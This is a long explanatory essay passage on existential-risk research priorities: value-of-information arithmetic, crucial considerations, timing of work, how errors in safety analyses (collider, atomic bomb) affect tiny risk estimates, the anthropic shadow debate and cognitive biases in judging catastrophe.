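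A search for a phrase misses any research that doesn't use it. Bostrom noted in the same paper that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks, and a study of smallpox vaccines need not mention human extinction. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a forum post from February 2019, repeated the comparison with Google Scholar results since 2018. "Human extinction" had 449 results and dung beetles had 1,830. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction total to 940, and adding terms for asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Changing the search settings cut the dung beetle results to 1,080 and put extinction ahead, but many of the papers counted under extinction were about something else.

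These counts support the premise that few academics studied extinction as such, but they are weaker evidence that more research would be productive. According to the post, a student can start studying dung beetles with some traps and a trip to a national park, whereas hardly anyone had listed the open questions about human extinction, and there were few reliable methods for answering them. If people neglect a subject partly because it is hard, an extra year of work on it may achieve less than the neglect suggests.

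### What a study is worth

Decision analysts value research by how much it improves a decision. Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. Programme A is certain to gain 1 unit of risk reduction. Programme B is equally likely to gain 5 units or to lose 5. B's expected result is zero, so a funder who knows no more than this chooses A and gets 1. If perfect research could reveal B's effect in advance, the funder would choose B in the half of cases where it helps and A in the other half. The expected result would be

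0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

The research is worth 2 units, twice as much as programme A.

Real studies can be wrong, so let q be the chance that a study is right about B, whichever way B would turn out. After a favourable finding, B's expected result is 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5, which is better than A only if q is above 0.6. A study that is better than a coin toss but right no more than 60% of the time therefore adds nothing, because the funder should choose A whatever the finding. Above 60%, the funder's expected result is 5q − 2.

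| Study is right | Expected result | Gain over choosing A at once |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 |

Most of the value comes from the possibility that B does harm. If B could only gain 5 or do nothing, its expected result would be 2.5. The funder would choose it without any research, and perfect information would add just half a unit. The research-first argument is therefore strongest where well-meant measures can backfire. Bostrom thought they easily could, because people might use talk of speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk overall.

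Some decisions are clear without quantifying anything. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of turning off the lights when leaving a room. Analysis matters more when there are trade-offs or scarce resources.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the same reasoning to a simplified model of nuclear war and impacts by bright asteroids and dark comets, which telescopes can easily miss. The funder could track and deflect asteroids for $7.5 billion or store a year's food for everyone on Earth for $1.8 trillion. Barrett found that the funder could pay up to $2 billion for research that gave perfect information, about a thousandth of the price of the food, before the cost of the research cancelled the improvement in risk reduction per dollar.

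That is an upper limit, since no real research removes all uncertainty. The figure is also unreliable even within the model, because Barrett's derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, and the two generally differ. But it gives some support to the premise that research costs little compared with the spending it guides.

### The pull of familiar methods

More research money does not guarantee research on the right things. Bostrom warned that it might go to minor dangers that suit established disciplines. He named machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, the simulation hypothesis and future synthetic biology as topics likely to be neglected, which would all require researchers to change direction more than they might like.

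Barrett's model shows how leaving out a risk because its probability is hard to estimate could mislead a funder. If the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, tracking asteroids reduces risk about 20 times as much per dollar as storing food, and has a 99.9% chance of being the better choice. If it also covers nuclear war, storing food becomes 2.5 times as good as tracking, because the food would also help people survive a nuclear winter, and has an 80% chance of being better. A funder who left out nuclear war would therefore be almost certain that tracking was the better choice, when storing food probably is.

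Bostrom's warning is in tension with the arithmetic of programmes A and B. Methods often become familiar because they work, and research is worth nothing to funders if it is too inaccurate to change their choice. A study of asteroids that is right 90% of the time may be a better use of money than a study of superintelligence that is right 55% of the time, even if superintelligence is the larger risk. The warning is a good reason to look for better methods on the hard topics, but it doesn't by itself justify moving money to them.

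### Crucial considerations

So far the research has concerned a choice between known programmes, but it might also reveal that a whole line of effort is mistaken. A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts, not just refine them. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk given in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) compared finding one to a hiker noticing that the magnet in their compass has come loose. The needle might now point anywhere, so the hiker's careful adjustments to the route and to how much water to carry are worthless.

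Successive crucial considerations can point in opposite directions, and Bostrom called such a sequence a deliberation ladder. The talk's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which could bring better medicine and clean energy. It could also bring new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps nobody should fund it. But somebody will probably develop it anyway, and it would be better if responsible people developed it first. They are already ahead, however, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. Then again, nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts sooner will take longer, leaving more time to prepare.

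Superintelligence could also remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the reverse, so it would be better for superintelligence to come first. That is a reason to oppose the funding. But open opposition might antagonise scientists whose help a small group of safety advocates would need. The advice has now changed six times, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that these were the last considerations that could change it.

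The same uncertainty affects modest improvements. Setting up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department might slightly speed up work on AI and so make the world worse in expectation. Bostrom was even unsure whether preventing small and medium catastrophes was good overall, since such catastrophes might prompt people to build safeguards against larger ones. He tentatively advised people to avoid hasty and irrevocable acts, look for missing considerations, and change plans less than a striking new argument seems to demand, because another argument may follow. He also recommended building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely about such questions.

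### Keeping choices open

People may also be wrong about what they should want. Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do whatever the delegates would agree on. In the 2012 paper, he concluded more broadly that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, when we know more.

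Suppose humanity is choosing between two permanent social orders, each equally likely to be the better one. The better one is worth 10 and the other nothing. Choosing now gives an expected value of 5. Waiting until people know which is better gives 10, so it would be worth giving up as much as 5 to keep the choice open. The calculation assumes that people will learn the answer and act on it, and that nothing destroys the choice in the meantime. An existential catastrophe would destroy it, so people with different values share a reason to prevent one.

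Not every increase in capacity is good. Bostrom wanted humanity to end up with far more technology, coordination and insight, but thought the order in which it gained them might be critical. If a technology gave huge destructive power to large numbers of individuals before people could coordinate to control it, civilisation might not last. The capacity worth building therefore includes the judgement to use power well.

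In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord used these ideas to suggest roughly when different kinds of work should be done. Someone who spends a decade on making AI safer might later find that AI was not the largest risk, that the work addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done it anyway. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, because distant threats are harder to make out, and it is a reason to leave specialised work until later. Finding a better direction, training people, raising money and building a movement are worth more when done early, because their effects accumulate. Resources such as money and political influence also remain useful if priorities change.

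Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much. He offered no data for these multiples. He therefore recommended more meta-level work over the following decade and more object-level research after that, with two exceptions. Some research has to start early because its many steps must be done in order. Some early research on particular dangers would also help to show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect and sustain a movement that might otherwise seem too abstract.

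### Objections

Research into crucial considerations has no natural end, because it can always uncover another one. A funder can stop when further study is unlikely to improve the decision by more than it costs, but judging that requires a guess about considerations nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom suggested that people who despair of reaching a stable view should give more weight to near-term and convenient goals until they find one. This would stop the research from going on indefinitely, but it could also lead people back to the ordinary causes that the argument for research gave them reason to look beyond.

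The lack of feedback is a more serious problem. As Bostrom pointed out, billions of people have tried to live a good life and have learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering civilisation over billions of years. Researchers may therefore not know how accurate they are, which is a separate problem from the chance of a hidden flaw in any one analysis. Suppose the funder choosing between A and B believes that a study is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 55%. Following the study gives an expected result of 0.75, which is worse than choosing A with no research. Putting research first is safe only if funders can tell roughly how far to trust the research.

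Researchers also benefit from the advice. In the FAQ, Bostrom told readers that most of them could probably help most effectively by donating money, and the first organisation he named was his own institute. This conflict of interest does not refute the advice, and Bostrom had been open about researchers' habit of asking for more research. One safeguard is to require, as Barrett's method does, a decision that the research could change and a list of the options. Much of the search for crucial considerations could not meet this requirement in advance, because its purpose is to find options and objections that nobody has listed.

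Finally, research takes time. If the study of programme B is right 80% of the time, it raises the expected result from 1 to 2, but a delay that halves the effect of both programmes would cancel the gain. A less accurate study justifies less delay. However, a funder with enough money can start programme A while researchers study B, and measures such as asteroid mapping and disease monitoring look much more like A than B. The objection applies mainly when research and action compete for the same people or money, or when a threat is close.

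### When a risk is no longer neglected

Ord's timetable depended on advanced AI being decades away. In the survey he used, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. By 2026, the decade he had set aside for meta-level work was over. In an interview that year, summarised by Wiblin, his median for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, and he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

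A shorter wait weakens the case for delaying specialised work. Such work is less likely to be aimed at the wrong problem when the systems are close enough to study, and investments have less time to grow. Money that would double in 24 years grows by only about 40% in 12. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should plan a portfolio of work with this uncertainty in mind. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord wants governments to hedge against an early arrival while also building institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may take many years. This replaces the 2014 sequence, which left most object-level research until later, with a plan to do both kinds of work at once.

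The premise that researchers have barely studied the risks has also weakened. By Jehn and colleagues' count, the number of studies on global catastrophic and existential risk rose from about 10 in 2010 to about 150 in 2023. Greaves and MacAskill call neglect "crucial" to their case for focusing on the far future, and are unsure whether that case would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney likewise describe the standard case for longtermism as concerning the value of additional effort at present, in a small set of choices. Bostrom, too, said only that research might "currently" be the best option.

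Yet research on a well-funded risk can redirect more spending. If programme B and its alternative were both 100 times as large, perfect information about B would be worth 200 units instead of 2. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the leading arguments that AI threatens human existence turned out to be weak, poverty, global health and climate change might become relatively more attractive causes. A convincing result in either direction would redirect far more work now than it could have in 2013. People also disagree about priorities within AI safety. One reader of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that relatively too much work went into alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

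For AI, the argument no longer supports putting research and capacity ahead of direct work, but it still supports funding studies that could change where a large budget goes. The original ranking is more plausible when few people have examined a danger, there is time to learn about it, and the available measures might do harm.

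## When doubt about an analysis outweighs its result

Research can guide a funder only if the funder knows roughly how far to trust it. That is hardest to judge when researchers conclude that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because even a small chance that they made a mistake may be much larger than the risk they report.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report's writers can estimate only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Anyone deciding what to do needs P(X), the probability that also allows for a mistake:

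P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose researchers estimate the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a hidden flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. For the reader, the case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the researchers' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering their estimate, even to zero, would barely change the total.

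*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Physicists have published no probability for this, but in a talk at Oxford the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The paper objects that such a small number means little unless we also consider how likely the estimate is to be flawed.

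The correction matters mainly for rare events with enormous stakes. If a report gives a risk of 10%, an extra one in a million is negligible. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is also negligible, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument often makes the risk more uncertain but not higher. An estimate of one in a billion, however, has almost no room to fall, so nearly any other value would be higher.

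### How often analyses fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions. One team had found that journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many papers with serious flaws are never retracted, though they allow that physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

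They also divide a sound argument into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being right given the parts before it, the whole argument has a 99.7% chance. History provides failures of every kind:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.
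- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also generates heat.

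These examples show that experts make mistakes even when the stakes are high, but they do not provide an error rate for safety reports. Most rounding errors do not change a paper's conclusion. A careful report could plausibly have a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, but no one has measured this.

An independent second argument can greatly reduce the chance of error. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is hard to secure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, points out that Kelvin made several separate calculations from well-established theories, and all of them made the Earth far too young. If half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed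 is about 1 in 2,000.

### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists faced this problem when they built the first atomic bomb. Some, including Arthur Compton, worried that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction around the planet. Three Manhattan Project scientists, including Edward Teller, argued against this possibility in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test.

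A reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. The three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. They still found that the losses exceeded the gains. They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", according to the abstract reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce. Even with such bombs, they expected the hot electrons to lose so much extra energy to light that a chain reaction would be impossible.

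Their report ended less confidently. The scientists allowed that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They concluded that unlimited spread was unlikely, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In effect, they warned that P(not A) was above zero. Teller had written in 1945 that the risk was greater at the first atomic test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He had a motive to stress the contrast, since he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb.

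In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked instead what it would take to set off such a reaction. They found that even if the oceans had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. Real conditions are so far from these that a modest error would not change the conclusion. Overlooking a reaction still might, and weapons designers had made that mistake with Castle Bravo.

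### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues used collider physics as their main test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more strangelets. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz answered in 1999 that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space. They argued that any dangerous strangelets would eventually end up in newly forming stars and destroy them. They calculated from the observed rate of exploding stars that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

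The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

For the Large Hadron Collider, the main worry was black holes. Physicists had assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this happening. Giddings and Mangano therefore made three arguments in 2008, each of which would still work if the ones before it failed:

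1. Several different theories imply that such black holes decay quickly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that the Earth stopped and captured, and it has survived them.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

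Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think the safety report settled the matter. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must stay below 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, though they did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

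The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. That rules out a high risk, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

### Does survival hide the danger?

Ord and colleagues also cited what they called a demonstrated flaw in the Brookhaven safety case. Tegmark and Bostrom had argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers always find that their own planet has survived. This selection effect, called the anthropic shadow, can make a 50% risk look like 9% in Ćirković and colleagues' model.

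Ćirković and colleagues expected the anthropic shadow to affect hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and that researchers estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description well, but exploding stars fit it less well because astronomers can count them in other galaxies. The extreme case is vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in its path. Because nobody could survive that, they were not reassured by Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays, and they criticised the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessors for relying on it.

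As a possible illustration of the shadow, they plotted the ages of known craters against their sizes. The corner for large, recent craters was nearly empty, as expected if such impacts would have prevented us from existing. But large impacts are rare anyway, so few should fall in any short period. In the forum discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a reader plotted the data again and found an impact in the supposedly empty corner and even less sign of a shadow than in the original graph.

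The more serious criticism concerns the logic. People often compare the shadow to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If you catch only large fish, you can't tell how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the fish, whereas humanity's survival depends heavily on how often deadly eruptions happen.

A numerical example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose one eruption has occurred in 11 periods, and people survive any eruption with a probability of 0.1. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 in a dangerous world and 1 in 11 in a safer one. Survival through all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely in the safer world. Among worlds with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely in the dangerous world, because survivors there must have been lucky, and this factor of 3.9 is the shadow.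 Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the safer world, where the true rate matches the observed one. Applying only the shadow leaves out the stronger evidence, a mistake Thomas compares to ignoring how common a disease is when reading a test result.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, while a human called Jack could not. But they know the same facts about the eruptions that did occur, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different estimates.

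Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the Earth's date of formation. If disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that the typical time between such disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Their correction left out good evidence, the 13.7 billion years without such a disaster, from which Thomas calculates a longer minimum of about 4.5 billion years.

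If Thomas is right, the supposed flaw in the Brookhaven case was not a flaw. This weakens the example but supports the wider point about error, because either the physicists or their critics misjudged what survival proves.

Not everyone accepts that the anthropic shadow vanishes. Whether it does depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence. Thomas holds that in ordinary cases they should match their beliefs to known chances, and set aside what they should think if they had no idea who or where they were. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, another forum post, argues that there is also no shadow under the self-sampling assumption, by which people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the effect but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by only one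 or two orders of magnitude, leaving millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could set it off, but this worry also depends on the shadow, so Thomas's argument counts against it too.

### How people misjudge catastrophe

People's biases, or systematic errors of judgement, also introduce flaws into the analyses they make. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, reviewed decades of psychological experiments on these biases and applied the findings to global risks.

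Overconfidence matters most for very small probabilities. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside, but 42.6% did. A second group, given training and feedback, still missed 19%. When people gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right, they were right 90% of the time. Experts do badly too. Seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

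Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without good statistics or a precise, well-tested model, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He makes an exception for calculations such as lottery odds, because lottery companies would go bankrupt if mathematicians could not reliably calculate a chance of one in 100 million. He also came to regard one of his own earlier estimates, a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would be developed between 2005 and 2025, as gibberish.

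People also tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, although every detail is another thing that could be false. In 1982, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the Soviet Union and the United States than other forecasters gave to the break in relations alone. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and it can make a long safety argument sound more reassuring than it should. If an argument depends on seven independent safeguards all working, and each works 90% of the time, all seven will work only 48% of the time.

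Other biases affect how seriously people take a danger:

- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Dams that prevent small floods can make people careless about large ones, and nobody can recall a human extinction.
- **Anchoring.** An irrelevant number can pull an estimate towards it. People who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 15 gave a median guess that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members. Those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.
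- **Scope neglect.** People offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in deaths may likewise add little to the public's concern.
- **Hindsight.** In an experiment based on a legal case, 24% of people thought a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among people who knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought so, and a warning about hindsight made no difference.

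Yudkowsky assured readers that these results were robust, but he wrote before psychologists began repeating famous experiments on a large scale. Anchoring has held up best. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project that repeated 13 effects with 36 groups of participants, found strong anchoring when people compared a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, with a high or low number before estimating it. A later project in the same series found no reliable effect from numbers that only appeared in the background, such as in a product's name. This casts doubt on Yudkowsky's broader claim that almost any information can contaminate a judgement.

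The evidence for the conjunction fallacy is more mixed. The best-known test describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 89% of the students in the original experiment ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Researchers who later repeated a related study found no support for the theory that people simply misread the word "probable", but they also found no fallacy with a second character, James, so the error may depend on the context.

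Few of the experiments involved questions about anything like extinction, and many used students as subjects. They are good evidence that people who estimate risks should expect to be overconfident, but they cannot show how large the error is in a particular report. The biases also do not all push estimates in the same direction. Overconfidence can make people too sure of an alarming forecast as easily as a reassuring one, and vivid stories can make a rare danger seem common.

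Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning if they look for them only in their opponents. Someone who thinks an estimate is biased should first find the mistake in it, because calling a physicist overconfident does not reveal which of the 30 steps in the physicist's estimate is wrong.

### Could the formula justify alarm about anything?

The least certain quantity in Ord and colleagues' formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They admit that we have very little idea what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider. The choice can decide the result. With a reported risk of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the total varies as follows:

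| Risk if the analysis is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A critic could stop almost any project by choosing the first row. In the collider example, a 1% chance of disaster given a flaw means 6,500 expected deaths, which is over the limit of 1,000, while a one-in-a-million chance means less than one expected death.

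Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but is less helpful when somebody can describe a mechanism, however speculative. For example, in 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater atomic test might start a fusion reaction in the sea, though he admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics.

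Even when a mechanism is speculative and the safety argument against it fails, other knowledge still limits the probability a critic can reasonably assign to disaster. For strangelets to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and those clumps would have to react readily with ordinary nuclei. If each condition had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the risk would be one in a thousand, even without a safety report. Physicists can debate each of those figures, which is more useful than debating a single guess at the overall risk.

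The two guesses also have to refer to the same kind of flaw. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, found mistakes in how versions of the Brookhaven analysis stated its probabilities, though these may have been only typing errors. If "not A" includes such slips, flaws are common but rarely dangerous. If it includes only errors that would overturn the conclusion, flaws are much rarer but more dangerous. Combining the high frequency of the first kind with the danger of the second exaggerates the risk. It is easy to make this mistake with Ord and colleagues' figure of 0.3% for an error somewhere in 30 steps, because many such errors would be harmless.

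They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and readers should accept the reported figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the answer is one in a million still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million. This is a fair reply to people who doubt the method, but the same reasoning applies to wilder guesses. Giving a 10% chance to the first row of the table raises the estimate to about one in 100,000.

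Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims stakes so enormous that even a minute probability seems to dictate what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on warnings about AI, considers this objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. It adds that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements, as the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* did. The point about probabilities does not help with colliders, where the claimed probabilities are tiny.

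Yudkowsky argues that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions, which would be worse. He says he does not know how to solve this problem.

The formula is easier to defend as a guide to how much checking a project needs than as a reason to ban the project. Another review costs little compared with a collider, and Ord and colleagues think good checks could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers look for independent arguments, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. Where a theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with the record of past accidents. Checking can stop when the remaining doubt is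 small compared with the stakes, although people will disagree about when that is.

Alarming arguments need the same treatment. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed, the overall estimate falls to about 90%.

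## Dividing the subject by hazard, vulnerability or system

The collider reports each dealt with a single danger. Much of the field has worked the same way, studying a list of hazards one at a time. Critics want researchers to start from the systems that people depend on, or from the weaknesses that could turn a shock into a catastrophe. A volcanic eruption that dims the sun and ruins harvests is a useful case for comparing these approaches, because each leads researchers to different questions, experts and remedies.

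### One hazard at a time

Ord's *The Precipice* goes hazard by hazard, starting with natural ones such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, then nuclear war and environmental damage, and finally future dangers such as engineered pandemics and AI. Ord gave each a probability of causing an existential catastrophe within the next century, from 1 in a billion for exploding stars to 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values. These are personal judgements, but they let readers compare very different dangers and see where they disagree with him.

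For an eruption, this approach starts with geology. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, defines a supereruption as one that produces about 1,000 cubic kilometres of volcanic deposits within days or weeks. That is at least 100 times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest 26,000 years ago at Taupō in New Zealand, and erosion has probably destroyed the traces of others. Hot flows of gas and rock would kill everyone nearby, and ash could bury farmland across much of a continent. The global danger comes mainly from sulphur gases, which form a haze high in the atmosphere and cool the planet for years. The harm therefore depends on the volcano's latitude and the sulphur in its gases, as well as the size of the eruption.

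Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> a year, or about one every 15,000 years. Over a century, that comes to roughly 1 in 150. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supereruption over the same period at 1 in 10,000. The two estimates imply that only about 1 supereruption in 67 would be an existential catastrophe. Volcanologists can help estimate how often supereruptions happen, but how many of them would ruin humanity's prospects depends largely on whether people could feed themselves through years of cold, which is a question outside volcanology.

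In *The Precipice*, Ord also discusses "risk factors", such as war between great powers, which make many existential catastrophes more likely. But he discusses them after the list of hazards, and his headline probabilities are for the hazards.

### Systems that fail

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues divide a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system fails, the failure spreads around the world, and people fail to prevent or limit the damage. Critical systems include the physical conditions for life, the body's cells and organs, ecosystems, and the networks that supply food, water and power. Failure can spread through air and ocean currents, through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, or through human links such as air travel and the internet. Failures of prevention include short-term thinking by individuals, badly designed institutions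 and weak international cooperation.

A volcanic eruption damages the food system, its haze spreads through the air, and the death toll depends on whether anyone has prepared. Described this way, it closely resembles an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, since all three could block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues suggest that planners who considered the three together would take more interest in producing food without sunlight, which would help in every case. Similarly, in Barrett's model, storing food became better value than tracking asteroids only when the analysis also covered nuclear war.

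A remedy that helps against several hazards is not necessarily the best one. Avin and colleagues accept that planners also need to know its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard, which their scheme does not provide. The scheme also leaves failures of prevention out of its main table, because they would split every scenario into many. This part of the scheme is the least developed but the most useful to policymakers, because a pandemic that began when governments neglected to monitor animal diseases calls for different policies from one that began with a laboratory accident.

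Avin and colleagues also hoped that combining systems with ways of spreading would lead researchers to dangers nobody had considered. It may, but an unstudied combination may also be harmless, and researchers would need some other way to tell whether it is dangerous.

### Weaknesses that need only a small push

Disaster researchers often treat risk as the product of three things: a hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure to it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024, first published in 2018) applies this idea to existential risk, calling a hazard "what kills us" and a vulnerability "how we die". Exposure links the two. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings can collapse.

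The equation is useful as a checklist, although vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units. If risk is a product, halving vulnerability reduces it as much as halving the hazard. That matters for supereruptions, which nobody has a credible way to prevent. Liu and colleagues accept that this reasoning does not apply to, for example, a physics experiment that made our region of space uninhabitable. No society could withstand that, so the only defence is to prevent it.

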